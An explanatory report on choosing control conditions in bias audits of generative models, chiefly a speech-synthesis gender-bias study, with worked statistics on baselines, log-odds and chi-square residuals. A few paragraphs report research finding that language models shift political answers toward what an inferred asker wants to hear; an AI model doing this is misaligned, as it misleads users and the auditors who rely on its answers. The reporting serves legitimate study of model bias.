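# Control groups in bias audits of generative models: empty prompts, generic persona prompts and neutral text

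## Why a bias audit needs a control condition

A bias audit of a generative model tests whether the model's outputs differ systematically by social group or lean towards one. The auditor gives the model a prompt such as "Act like a nurse", collects many outputs and counts how often they present a woman, a man or a member of another group being studied. A control condition is a comparison prompt meant to carry no information about the attribute being measured. It may be blank, refer to an unspecified person or describe the weather.

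A control condition can reverse the conclusion of a bias audit. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) found that the speech model Parler-TTS Large v1 produced a female voice 75.7% of the time when given no style instruction, and 61.2% of the time when told to speak like a manager. The manager instruction therefore shifted the output towards male voices by 14.5 percentage points. An auditor who had only the 61.2% figure would probably have reported a shift towards female voices.

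On its own, the 61.2% share of female voices in the "manager" recordings is compatible with almost any effect of the word. If the model had also produced 61.2% female voices without an instruction, "manager" would have changed nothing, whereas with a baseline of 30% it would have pushed the output strongly towards women.

### Generator, prompt and evaluator

The generator is the model under test, and it may produce text, images or speech. Parler-TTS Large v1, for example, is an openly available text-to-speech model with 2.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It takes two written inputs. A content prompt supplies the words to speak, such as a question about the library's weekend hours, and a style prompt describes how to speak them. Some style prompts indicate a gender, such as "speak in a cheerful boyish voice", while others, such as "act like a manager", leave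 it open. Speech is convenient for an audit because the model has to produce some voice even when the prompt leaves gender open, and listeners will nearly always hear that voice as male or female. A written answer can leave the manager's gender out.

Kuan and Lee studied the style prompt, so "no prompt" in their experiment means a blank style prompt. The model still received a sentence to read aloud.

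The evaluator labels or scores the outputs. It can be a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), another language model, or a group of human raters. Kuan and Lee used a classifier that labels each recording "female", "male" or "child", and they disregarded the third label because it rarely came up. The 61.2% figure is therefore the share of recordings that this classifier labelled female. A synthetic voice has no speaker whose gender could be checked, so "gender" here means only how the voice sounds, in two categories because the classifier's training data had no others.

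### From samples to a share

A generator of this kind builds its output piece by piece. At each step it computes probabilities for the possible next pieces and draws one at random, so the same instruction can produce a woman's voice on one run and a man's on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely pieces. Kuan and Lee set it to 1.0, which keeps the model's own probabilities, apart from a cut-off that excludes the least likely pieces. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025) reports similar variation in language models, which write noticeably different programs when given an identical prompt again.

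One recording can only give a share of 0% or 100%, so auditors generate many and count. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of image generators, sets out the usual procedure. The auditor draws N samples under one condition, the evaluator assigns each a 1 or a 0, and the estimated share is the average:

p̂ = (1/N) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the samples, and f(x) is 1 if the evaluator places sample x in the group of interest and 0 otherwise. Kuan and Lee generated 500 recordings for each occupation, using five phrasings of the instruction and ten sentences to speak, with ten repetitions of every combination. A share of 61.2% means the evaluator labelled 306 of the 500 recordings female.

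An audit needs enough samples to estimate a rate precisely. Each label is a yes or a no, so the count behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. *How I Met Your Bias* therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a deliberately cautious 95% range for such counts. If six out of ten voices are female, the range runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to be of much use. If 306 out of 500 are female, it extends a little over four points either side of 61.2%.

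Smaller samples can be enough for other purposes. In the secure-code benchmark, the average, median and quartiles of the security results did not differ substantially between 10 samples per prompt and 100. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, takes only five samples per prompt. Each prompt's score is the share of its five responses that the evaluator labels violent, so only six scores are possible. Five samples are workable because the audit averages these scores over a whole set of prompts, but an auditor who wants a verdict on one prompt needs far more.

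The coin-toss calculation also covers only random variation between draws and leaves out the effect of the instruction's wording. Across their five phrasings, which include "Act like a manager" and "Imagine yourself as a manager", Kuan and Lee compute a margin of 12.0 points for the manager figure. That is much larger than random draws alone would likely produce with 500 recordings, so the phrasing itself seems to matter a good deal. Their margin for the empty prompt is 5.6 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 14.5-point gap between them has a margin of roughly 13 points. The shift towards men is therefore probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

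### Three sources of a skewed share

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) examined how the set of prompts, the metric, the automatic labelling tool and the sampling strategy affect audits of text completion. It found that such audits readily contradict one another when these settings change. A reader who sees a skewed share therefore has to ask whether the skew came from the generator, the prompt or the evaluator.

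A generator's output may be skewed even when nobody has given it an instruction. When the style prompt is blank, for example, three quarters of Parler-TTS Large v1's voices are female. An auditor could not have guessed this without running the model, because Kuan and Lee counted more hours of male speech than of female speech in the training data. The generator's inherent bias is the skew that appears under a control condition, measured against an outside standard such as equal shares.

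The prompt may add a skew of its own. If the model has learned to associate managers with men, the word "manager" will raise the share of male voices above its usual level. The prompt-induced bias is the change in the outputs when the prompt under study replaces the control. In the manager example, it is 14.5 points towards men.

Finally, the evaluator may mislabel outputs. If a classifier labels one in ten male voices as female but labels every female voice correctly, an even split will be measured as 55% female. *How I Met Your Bias* calls the evaluator an "oracle", which implies that its labels are correct.

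A single share mixes all of this together, and the control condition is an attempt to separate the prompt's effect from the rest. When a prompt names a social group, the obvious comparison is the same prompt with a different group, and *MIRAGE* compares matched prompts of this sort. "Manager" has no such counterpart. An auditor could substitute "nurse" or "plumber", but those words have associations of their own, so the comparison wouldn't show which occupation had moved the model. The alternative is a prompt with nothing relevant in it, and Kuan and Lee tried three kinds.

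An empty prompt leaves the style instruction blank, so it comes closest to showing what the generator does when nobody steers it. But it removes the whole instruction along with the word "manager", so the difference between the two prompts' results also includes any effect the phrase "Act like a" has on the voice.

A generic persona prompt tells the model to imitate an unspecified person, as in "Act like an average person". This keeps the form of the instruction and changes only whom the model is told to imitate. The drawback is that the model may have learned to associate the average person with a particular gender.

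Neutral text fills the slot with words unrelated to speakers or voices. One of Kuan and Lee's examples is "Morning dew sparkled on the grass, catching the first rays of sunlight". The model receives a normal English sentence, as in the manager condition, though it is an odd style instruction.

Auditors call a control "neutral" when they intend it to have no bearing on gender, but they can't tell by reading a sentence about dew and sunlight whether the generator will respond to it that way. Controls also account for the evaluator less reliably than for the generator, because a classifier may make different mistakes on manager voices than on control voices.

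### A control is different from a reference standard

There is another way to judge the 61.2%, which is to hold it against a figure from outside the model. Such a figure is a reference standard. Equal shares are the simplest one. Labour statistics are another: according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 41.8% of American management jobs in 2025 and 47.1% of all jobs. (Both are averages over eleven months, since a government shutdown prevented the collection of data for October.)

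| Yardstick | Female share | Manager voices (61.2%) compared with it | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 11.2 points higher | towards women |
| US management jobs, 2025 | 41.8% | 19.4 points higher | towards women |
| All US jobs, 2025 | 47.1% | 14.1 points higher | towards women |
| Same model, empty prompt | 75.7% | 14.5 points lower | towards men |

The last row is the only comparison with a control, and the only one that points towards men. Yet people call the result "bias" in every row. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard, and add that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. The standard can come from the model's own behaviour, as with a control, or from outside the model, as with a reference standard, and a departure from either counts as bias under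 this definition.

Measured against equal shares, Parler-TTS Large v1 has an inherent bias of 25.7 points towards women under the empty prompt. The manager prompt induces a bias of 14.5 points towards men, which brings the voices closer to an even split and leaves a bias of 11.2 points towards women. If "manager" had no effect on this model, about three in four managers would sound like women, so it is not safe to assume that removing a prompt-induced bias always makes the outputs more balanced.

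Which comparison matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the model will voice the managers in a training course, the auditor needs to know what mix of voices listeners will hear, so the right comparison is 61.2% against a reference standard. Listeners hear the same skew whether it comes from the word "manager" or from the model's default. An auditor who wants to know what the model associates with managers needs the control, because the mix of voices alone does not separate that association from the default.

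Choosing a reference standard also takes judgement. "Manager" covers many jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share of women at 8.5% among construction managers and 79.6% among human resources managers. The share of women among the model's managers is well above the first figure and below the second, so the direction of the measured bias depends on which figure the audit uses. The prompt does not specify the kind of manager. An American workforce figure may also be the wrong target for a speech model that people anywhere can download.

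Matching labour statistics and producing equal shares are also different goals. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, describe one practitioner who wants a language model's associations between gender and occupation to match the real workforce without exaggerating it, and another who wants no association at all. They reviewed 90 bias tests for language models and found that 22% did not make clear how a good model would behave, and that many others were built around the second practitioner's goal without discussing it. A control can show that "manager" moved the voices by 14.5 points, but somebody still has to decide whether the word should move them at all.

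## Theory: what a comparison with a control can identify

Suppose for now that the evaluator labels every output correctly, and that the auditor has drawn enough samples to ignore random variation. Let p(c) be the share of outputs with the attribute of interest under condition c, and let r be the reference standard. The gap between a prompt's share and the standard then splits into two parts:

p(prompt) − r = [p(control) − r] + [p(prompt) − p(control)]

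The first bracket is the inherent bias and the second is the prompt-induced bias.

Suppose the standard is equal shares, so r is 50%. If a generator produces 60% female voices under the control and 75% for "Act like a nurse", the total bias is 25 points, of which 10 are inherent and 15 come from the prompt. If another generator produces 80% female voices under the control and 65% for "Act like a plumber", the total bias is 15 points towards women, which is 30 inherent points minus the 15 that the prompt removes. The total is only half the inherent bias, and its direction is opposite to that of the prompt's effect. If the shares are 70% under the control and 50% under the prompt, the inherent bias and the prompt's effect cancel. An audit against equal shares would then find no bias, although the prompt lowers the female share by 20 points.

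The equation holds for any control, because the control's share is added once and subtracted once. It therefore can't be used to judge whether a control is a good one. Suppose the auditor of the plumber prompt switches from a control that gives 80% to one that gives 70%. The inherent bias falls from 30 points to 20, the prompt-induced bias shrinks from −15 to −5, and the total stays at 15. The reference standard doesn't appear in the second bracket, so two auditors who disagree about the right share of female plumbers can still agree on the effect of the word "plumber", provided they use the same control.

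### Percentage points and log-odds

The control's value limits how large a difference in percentage points can be. Parler-TTS Large v1 produces 75.7% female voices when the style prompt is blank, so a prompt can raise that share by at most 24.3 points but could lower it by as much as 75.7. If the default were 98%, a prompt could raise it by at most two points, and even a word that the model links very strongly with women would appear to have almost no effect.

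Log-odds have no such limit. The log-odds of a share p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 3.89 at 98%, and keeps growing as the share approaches 100%. The way generators work also gives some reason to use log-odds. If a model determined the gender of a voice in a single draw between two options, at a temperature of 1.0, the log-odds would equal the difference between the two options' scores. A word that added a fixed amount to that difference would then shift the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. Real speech models make many draws per recording, so this is only a rough justification. The decomposition also works in log-odds if every share in it is converted.

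The two scales can disagree about which prompt has the larger effect, as in this invented case:

| Condition | Female share | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 90% | | |
| "Act like a nurse" | 98% | +8 | +1.69 |
| "Act like a plumber" | 75% | −15 | −1.10 |

"Plumber" has nearly twice the effect of "nurse" in percentage points, but "nurse" has the larger effect in log-odds. "Nurse" raises the odds of a female voice from 9 to 1 (90%) to 49 to 1 (98%), while "plumber" lowers them to 3 to 1 (75%). The ranking can differ between the two measures only if the prompts shift the result in opposite directions or the starting points differ, as when an auditor compares two models.

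Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, provide a real example. They asked six language models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, and counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The share was 70–77% when the questions came without an introduction. It rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

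If we take a figure from the middle of each range, the share rises from 73% to 89% or falls to 29%. The fall is nearly three times as large as the rise in percentage points (44 against 16) but less than twice as large in log-odds (1.89 against 1.10), so the ceiling probably explains part of the asymmetry but not all of it. Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models leaning furthest left at the start moved least under the progressive cue and most under the conservative one, as expected if there is a ceiling. But there are only six models, and both quantities they correlate include the starting position, which would produce some of this pattern even without a ceiling.

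Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit someone worried about how many listeners hear a man, because they measure changes in the share of outputs. Log-odds are unstable near 0% and 100% and have no finite value at either. One additional female voice, from 498 to 499 out of 500, raises the log-odds by about 0.7, more than a shift from 50% to 60% does. An audit that publishes the raw shares lets readers compute either measure.

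### What each control holds fixed

Comparing "Act like a manager" with a control attributes the effect of every difference between the two prompts to the word "manager", and how much the prompts differ depends on the control.

| Style prompt | Words | "Act like" frame | Someone to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Act like a manager" | 4 | yes | a manager |
| Empty | 0 | no | nobody |
| "Act like a person" | 4 | yes | an unspecified person |
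| "Morning dew sparkled on the grass …" | 12 | no | nobody |

Only "Act like a person" matches the manager prompt in length and grammar. The sentence about dew is three times as long as the manager prompt. Even the generic persona match is incomplete, because Kuan and Lee also give "an ordinary person" and "an average person" as examples, which add an adjective. Their generic examples all begin with "Act like", so they match only one of the five phrasings used for each occupation.

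A control prompt can differ from the full prompt in length as well as content, which is easy to overlook. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to simulated people seeking help. Another model plays each person from a long description. The "placebo control" removes the psychological profile and leaves age, occupation and the other biographical details identical to the byte, which shortens the prompt by 72%, from 6,243 characters to 1,723. If the simulated person then behaves differently, the cause could be the missing profile or the shorter prompt. Filler text could restore the length, but it may have effects of its own.

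A control can also contain too much. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) studies how models with assigned personas perceive urban images. Its "no-persona" prompt describes the model as "an impartial image annotator" and instructs it to judge "without any personal or demographic lens". This amounts to a persona with a job and an order to be objective. Comparing a demographic persona with this control shows how the persona differs from an impartial annotator, but the model may behave differently when it has no role.

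These controls correspond roughly to two kinds of control arm in clinical trials. An empty prompt resembles a no-treatment arm, and a generic persona resembles a placebo arm, in which patients take a pill without the active ingredient. Comparing a drug with no treatment measures the effect of the ingredient plus the effects of taking a pill, while comparing it with a placebo is meant to isolate the effect of the ingredient. Neutral text is a looser placebo, rather like an inert injection in a trial of a pill.

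An auditor who runs both an empty prompt and a generic persona can split the prompt's effect again:

p(prompt) − p(empty) = [p(prompt) − p(generic)] + [p(generic) − p(empty)]

The last bracket does not contain the prompt under study, so for a given generator, switching from one control to the other changes the measured bias of every occupation by the same number of points. Suppose the empty prompt gives 70% female voices and the generic persona gives 60%. A manager prompt that gives 55% has a measured bias of 15 points towards men relative to the empty prompt and 5 points towards men relative to the generic persona. A teacher prompt that gives 65% has a measured bias of 5 points towards men relative to the empty prompt and 5 points towards women relative to the generic persona. The direction of the measured bias reverses for exactly those occupations whose share of female voices lies between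 the shares for the two controls.

The 10-point difference between the controls measures the effect of writing "Act like a person" in a blank field. That includes the effects of the frame, the extra words and whatever the model has learned about the word "person". In a drug trial, the corresponding difference is the effect of taking a pill that contains no drug. But if "person" leans towards one gender, the subtraction can't separate that lean from the effect of the frame.

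*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) relies on a comparison of this type. One of its baselines gives the model a persona without telling it to flatter, and another removes the persona altogether. The contrast between them measures the combined effect of the persona and the text that describes it, although it is meant to isolate the persona. The effect of the added text need not be large in practice. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) compared many personas on questions designed to reveal social bias, and its control personas scored close to the condition with no persona. For those models and questions, adding a persona frame seems to have mattered little, unless the effects of the frame and the persona offset each other.

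### Can any prompt be a zero dose?

Nobody can leave the active ingredient out of a sentence and check that it is gone, as a chemist can with a pill, because the ingredient is whatever the model has learned to associate with the words.

Törnberg and Schimmel gave models a bare list of questions, the default prompt in political audits, and asked them to describe the person who was probably asking. Of 353 responses, 94% named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the person had claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the models clearly infer something about who is asking even from the default prompt.

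Instructing the model to be neutral is not a reliable remedy. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five language models simulate a user. They changed one trait, such as the user's appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case, shifted. They counted shifts of more than 0.15, or 15 percentage points when there are two options. When the prompt stated a clear colour preference, at most 3.6% of 477 simulated settings shifted by that much. When it stated that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% did, depending on the model.

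Their test of neutrality requires the split between the colours to stay the same when the appetite for risk changes, but the split need not be even. The same applies to controls in a bias audit. A control that yields 70% female voices is not faulty for that reason, since the generator may produce that share whenever gender doesn't come up.

An empty prompt has no words to carry an association. But if a model was trained on recordings paired with written descriptions, its training data may contain few or no blank descriptions, so it may not respond to a blank one as it would to an ordinary, irrelevant one. The 75.7% from Parler-TTS Large v1 is a valid measurement of the model's output when the description is blank, but it may not represent the model's "default" in any wider sense.

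### One instruction, many wordings

Medical statisticians have a theory for a closely related problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that several surgeons perform with different skill. Write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under treatment a in version k, where k identifies the surgeon. "Treatment variation irrelevance" is the assumption that

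Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for every patient and every pair of versions. If it fails, "the effect of surgery" has no single value until someone specifies which surgeons operate, and how often.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it combines the variable of interest with the words that express it. An auditor cannot give a model the concept of a manager without putting it into words. The female share may differ between "Act like a manager" and "Think and respond like a manager", just as the results of the same operation may differ between two surgeons.

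The control also has versions, which is less common in medicine. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, which deals with liver transplants, allows for donated livers of varying quality but treats going without a transplant as a single condition. A generic persona prompt can be worded in several ways, and the wording can change the result. Suppose "Act like a person" gives 60% female voices, "Act like an average person" gives 80%, and the manager prompt gives 70% in any wording. The manager prompt then shifts the voices 10 points towards women relative to the first control and 10 points towards men relative to the second. Relative to an equal mixture of the two controls, it has no effect, and relative to a mixture with three parts of "a person" to one of "an average person", it shifts the voices 5 points towards women. VanderWeele and Hernan make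 the same point about trials, where "treatment is on average better than control" holds only for the mix of versions in the study, and some version of the control might still be better than every version of the treatment.

Theorists disagree about which part of the theory should account for this problem. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* disputes the view that multiple versions of a treatment threaten the rule connecting observed outcomes with hypothetical ones. It argues that the rule is a theorem, which needs no change even when the versions have side effects. An auditor doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because it doesn't affect whether the wording changes the share.

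Yang and colleagues take three ways to respond from the medical literature. The simplest is to fix the wording. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a heart-transplant trial whose protocol specifies the anaesthesia, surgical technique and aftercare so that all patients get the same version of the treatment. An auditor can standardize more strictly than a hospital, by sending exactly the same characters every time. In the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) counts an intervention as well defined if it gives each individual a unique outcome or a unique distribution of outcomes. A fixed prompt sent to a fixed model with fixed settings meets this criterion.

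Using one prompt template narrows what an audit can show. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of 41 occupations, used the single template "Generate a profile for: [occupation] in the United States" to keep its models comparable, and acknowledges that its findings are tied to that way of asking. For most models it collected 10,000 profiles per occupation, which makes random variation very small but doesn't show what a different template would have produced.

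Another response is to vary the wording and see whether the effect survives. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three introductions that they considered politically unmarked, from an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a survey. On the 30 most partisan questions, they measured how far the models' answers moved away from those of Democrats, on a scale whose maximum is 1. Compared with the default prompt, the student introduction made practically no difference, the American one shifted the answers by 0.035 and the retiree one by 0.032. An introduction from a conservative Republican shifted them by 0.47. None of the possible controls is provably neutral, but the choice between them hardly matters for an effect more than ten times the spread between them, though it would matter a great deal for an effect of 0.04.

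Finally, the auditor can average over many wordings. *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) recommends this when survey researchers don't know exactly which side effects the placebo, an irrelevant text shown to the control group, should cancel out. Yang and colleagues use a variant with harmless rewording as the baseline, "perhaps like a placebo". Averaging makes the result depend less on any single wording. But the auditor must also choose weights, and as the manager example shows, different weights can give different answers even when every share is known exactly.

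### The blank prompt and the prompts people send

One set of weights has an obvious claim to attention, namely how often users send each prompt. If a fraction w₁ of requests use prompt 1, a fraction w₂ use prompt 2 and so on, the share across all requests is

p(use) = w₁ × p(1) + w₂ × p(2) + … + wₙ × p(n)

The empty prompt enters this sum only to the extent that users leave the field blank. Suppose a speech generator gives 75% female voices when the prompt is blank, but all its users write a prompt. Half of them ask for a calm narrator, and 50% of those voices are female. Another 30% ask for a newsreader (20% female), and the remaining 20% ask for a cheerful host (80% female). The share of female voices in use is 25 + 6 + 16 = 47%. Compared with equal shares, the model has an inherent bias of 25 points towards women under the empty prompt, while the voices people hear lean 3 points towards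 men. If the newsreader and host requests swapped frequencies, the share in use would rise to 53% without any change to the model.

The average can also serve as a baseline. A manager prompt that gives 60% female voices is 15 points below the blank prompt and 13 points above the average request. The first comparison shows the effect of adding the instruction to a blank field, and the second shows whether managers sound different from the voices users normally get. Some users explicitly ask for a man or a woman, so the average reflects their choices as well as the model's tendencies. An auditor interested only in the model's tendencies can exclude those requests from the average.

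Computing such an average requires a record of real requests, which outside auditors often lack. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 61 of the 90 bias tests they reviewed examined only the underlying language model, apart from any application. In 2023 they knew of no study showing a clear relationship between a model's behaviour in such tests and its behaviour when people use it to generate text. Törnberg and Schimmel reach a similar view of political audits. A model that looks progressive under the default prompt gives recognisably conservative answers to a user who claims to be conservative, so its average lean in use depends heavily on who its users are.

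## A speech experiment with three control groups

Kuan and Lee judged every occupation in their speech audit against three kinds of control and published the shares they based each judgment on. Readers can use these shares to work out what the results would have been with a different control.

### Models, occupations and controls

The audit covers four versions of Parler-TTS. Large v1 and the smaller Mini v1 (880 million parameters) were trained on the same 45,000 hours of audio. Mini v0.1 is the same size as Mini v1 but was trained on only 10,500 hours. Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 trained further on Expresso, a dataset of expressive speech. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Parler-TTS Mini*, this improved control over emotions and over four consistent voices (Jerry, Thomas, Elisabeth and Talia).

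The occupations came from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias, and from a list of gender-stereotyped jobs written by the language model GPT-4o. The paper reports 109 occupations, but its tables give results for 104. Each occupation went into five templates: "Act like a …", "Take on the role of a …", "Imagine yourself as a …", "Think and respond like a …" and "Do what a … would do". Each of the four models produced 500 clips per occupation, for a total of 208,000 clips across the 104 occupations.

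The gender classifier is built on wav2vec 2.0, a general-purpose speech model, and its labels largely matched those of three human listeners on a sample of clips. Kuan and Lee also measured emotion and speaking rate and found no significant effect of occupation on either.

Parler-TTS normally receives style prompts that describe how a voice should sound. The example on Hugging Face's documentation page for Mini v1, *parler tts mini v1*, describes a named speaker's voice as monotone, slightly fast and recorded close to the microphone. "Act like a manager" and a sentence about the weather don't much resemble that example, so both the occupation prompts and the controls give the model unusual input.

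The table lists the exact wording of every control and the percentage of its clips that the classifier labelled female. The paper gives no group averages, so those in the table were calculated for this report from the paper's published percentages, as were the counts and margins later in this section.

| Style prompt | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 75.7 | 71.4 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
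| Act like a person. | 92.6 | 57.4 | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| Act like an ordinary person. | 72.4 | 81.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| Act like an average person. | 79.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |
| Act like a regular person. | 80.4 | 76.2 | 9.0 | 49.1 |
| *Average of the four generic personas* | 81.1 | 72.8 | 10.1 | 32.7 |
| The leaves turned bright colors, marking the arrival of the cool autumn season. | 93.0 | 86.4 | 13.0 | 50.0 |
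| Raindrops gently tapped on the window as the storm passed through the quiet town. | 94.0 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 81.8 |
| The campfire crackled softly as the flames danced in the cool night air. | 75.0 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 31.6 |
| The sun set behind the mountains, casting long shadows over the valley. | 37.4 | 74.8 | 23.0 | 74.7 |
| The clouds parted, revealing a brilliant sunset with vibrant shades of orange and pink. | 96.6 | 93.0 | 34.2 | 70.2 |
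| A river flowed calmly through the forest, reflecting the tall trees on its surface. | 83.2 | 84.2 | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Snow covered the landscape, transforming the world into a quiet, white wonderland. | 96.0 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Morning dew sparkled on the grass, catching the first rays of sunlight. | 59.1 | 79.8 | 11.4 | 89.3 |
| The sound of the river echoed softly between the rocks as it flowed downstream. | 72.6 | 77.2 | 18.6 | 56.4 |
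| A small bird perched on a branch, singing softly to the morning light. | 81.6 | 83.4 | 22.0 | 63.0 |
| *Average of the ten neutral sentences* | 78.9 | 82.6 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

The appendix lists the generic personas only in their "Act like" form, but Kuan and Lee probably ran them through all five templates, as they did the occupations. The tables list "regular person" among the occupations, and on Mini Expresso the published margin for "person" across templates is 17.0 points, about four times what random draws alone would produce. If the personas did go through all five templates, they match the occupation prompts more closely than the appendix implies.

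### How much the controls disagree

With no style prompt, 76% of the voices from Large v1 are female, compared with about one eighth of those from Mini v0.1. The training data does not explain this difference. Men account for 56% of the labelled hours behind both v1 models (24,390, against 19,110 for women) and almost the same percentage behind Mini v0.1 (5,880 against 4,680). Men's share of the recordings is higher for Mini v0.1 than for the v1 models (69% against 56%), but a 56% male share gives no reason to expect mostly female voices from Large v1.

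On Large v1, the three kinds of control produce roughly the same average share of female voices, at 75.7%, 81.1% and 78.9%. The last figure is an average over ten neutral sentences, which individually range from 37.4% to 96.6%. Both extremes describe a sunset: the lowest share comes from a sentence about long shadows over a valley, and the highest from one about orange and pink clouds. A stereotype linking pink to women and mountains to men doesn't explain the difference, because on Mini Expresso the valley sentence gives 74.7% female voices, more than the pink one does. The sentence about dew is the second most male of the ten on Large v1 and the most female on Mini Expresso. The gender a sentence favors evidently depends on the model, so an auditor could not pick a set of sentences that is safe for all four models.

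The share of female voices also varies among the generic personas. On Mini Expresso, "regular" gives 49.1% female voices, but the near-synonyms "ordinary" and "average" give 18.8% and 14.6%. "Person" gives a share 20 percentage points higher than "ordinary person" on Large v1, but 24 points lower on Mini v1.

Mini Expresso has the largest differences between kinds of control: 20.8% for the empty prompt, 32.7% for the personas and 63.7% for the neutral sentences. The model has only four consistent voices, two with men's names and two with women's, so it may switch speaker in response to small changes in the text, though the audit did not test this explanation.

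### Testing "manager" with chi-square

To decide whether an occupation is biased, Kuan and Lee compare its clips with those of a control group in a chi-square test. The test asks whether two sets of counts could plausibly come from the same underlying share. On Mini Expresso, 46.6% of the "manager" clips are female, which gives these counts against the empty prompt:

| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
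| "Manager" | 233 | 267 | 500 |
| Empty prompt | 104 | 396 | 500 |
| Both | 337 | 663 | 1,000 |

If the word "manager" made no difference, both rows should have about the same female share, and the best estimate of it would be the combined one, 33.7%. The expected number of female manager clips is therefore 33.7% of 500, or 168.5. The test compares this expected count E with the observed count O by means of a residual:

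(O − E)/√E = (233 − 168.5)/√168.5 ≈ 5.0

Dividing by √E puts the difference on the scale of random variation, since a count that averages 168.5 typically varies by roughly its square root. The chi-square statistic is the sum of the squared residuals over the table's four cells, about 74 here. Random variation alone would push it above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the difference is easily significant by the usual standard.

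The paper reports 5.0 for this comparison. Its results tables give the larger of the absolute residuals for female and male clips. The same calculation reproduces the published values for the other comparisons if the persona group contains 2,000 clips (500 for each of four prompts) and the neutral group contains 5,000 (500 for each of ten prompts).

| Control on Mini Expresso | Female share | "Manager" (46.6%): gap in points | Residual | "Fisherman" (39.1%): gap in points | Residual |
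|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 20.8% | +25.8 | 5.0 | +18.3 | 3.7 |
| Generic personas | 32.7% | +13.9 | 4.2 | +6.4 | 2.0 |
| Neutral sentences | 63.7% | −17.1 | 5.6 | −24.6 | 8.0 |

Every comparison in this table is statistically significant. The word "manager" makes Mini Expresso's voices more female than they are with no style prompt or with a generic persona, and more male than they are with a neutral sentence. An auditor who had run only one of these controls would have reported a significant result whose direction depended on the control chosen. On Large v1, where the controls have similar averages, "manager" makes the voices more male than they are with any of the controls.

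"Fisherman" changes direction in the same way, although Kuan and Lee name it, with "nurse", as an occupation whose bias is strong and consistent across all models. Their description holds for "nurse", whose voices are more female than the average of each kind of control on all four models. For "fisherman", it holds against every kind of control only on Large v1 and Mini v1. On Mini v0.1, "fisherman" differs significantly only from the generic personas, and it leans female relative to them. On Mini Expresso, the description holds only when the neutral sentences are the control.

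The paper also says that fishermen, electricians, plumbers, carpenters and mechanics consistently show a strong male bias. On Mini Expresso, all five produce female voices more often than the empty prompt does. On Mini v1, "electrician" gives 88.8% female voices, more than any of the three control averages, so the claim doesn't hold there whichever control is used.

On Mini Expresso, all 104 occupations are significantly more female than the empty prompt, and 57 are also significantly more male than the neutral sentences. On Large v1, only five occupations fall between the highest and lowest control averages, and none of the five differs significantly from any of the three controls.

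The most awkward result in the paper's tables is for "regular person", one of the four generic personas, which the tables test as if it were an occupation. On Mini Expresso its residuals are 5.4, 4.9 and 4.8, very close to those of "manager", and it also leans female against the empty prompt and the personas and male against the neutral sentences. So a prompt that names no occupation comes out about as biased as "manager", even when the comparison group includes its own clips. Eight of the ten neutral sentences also differ significantly from the neutral group as a whole. The campfire sentence and "electrician" both give 31.6% female voices on this model, so the campfire sentence would get the same residual of 10.4 that the paper reports for electricians.

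### Why the residual is not an effect size

Kuan and Lee use the size of the residual as a measure of how strong a bias is, and shade their table accordingly. Two results from Large v1 show the trouble with this:

| Control on Large v1 | Clips | "Fisherman" (10.4%): gap in points | Residual | "Nurse" (99.4%): gap in points | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 500 | −65.3 | 11.1 | +23.7 | 7.5 |
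| Generic personas | 2,000 | −70.7 | 22.0 | +18.3 | 8.4 |
| Neutral sentences | 5,000 | −68.5 | 26.6 | +20.6 | 9.5 |

For "fisherman", the gap and the difference in log-odds (3.3, 3.6 and 3.5) are about the same whichever control the auditor uses, but the residual more than doubles across the controls. For "nurse", the empty prompt gives the largest gap and the smallest residual.

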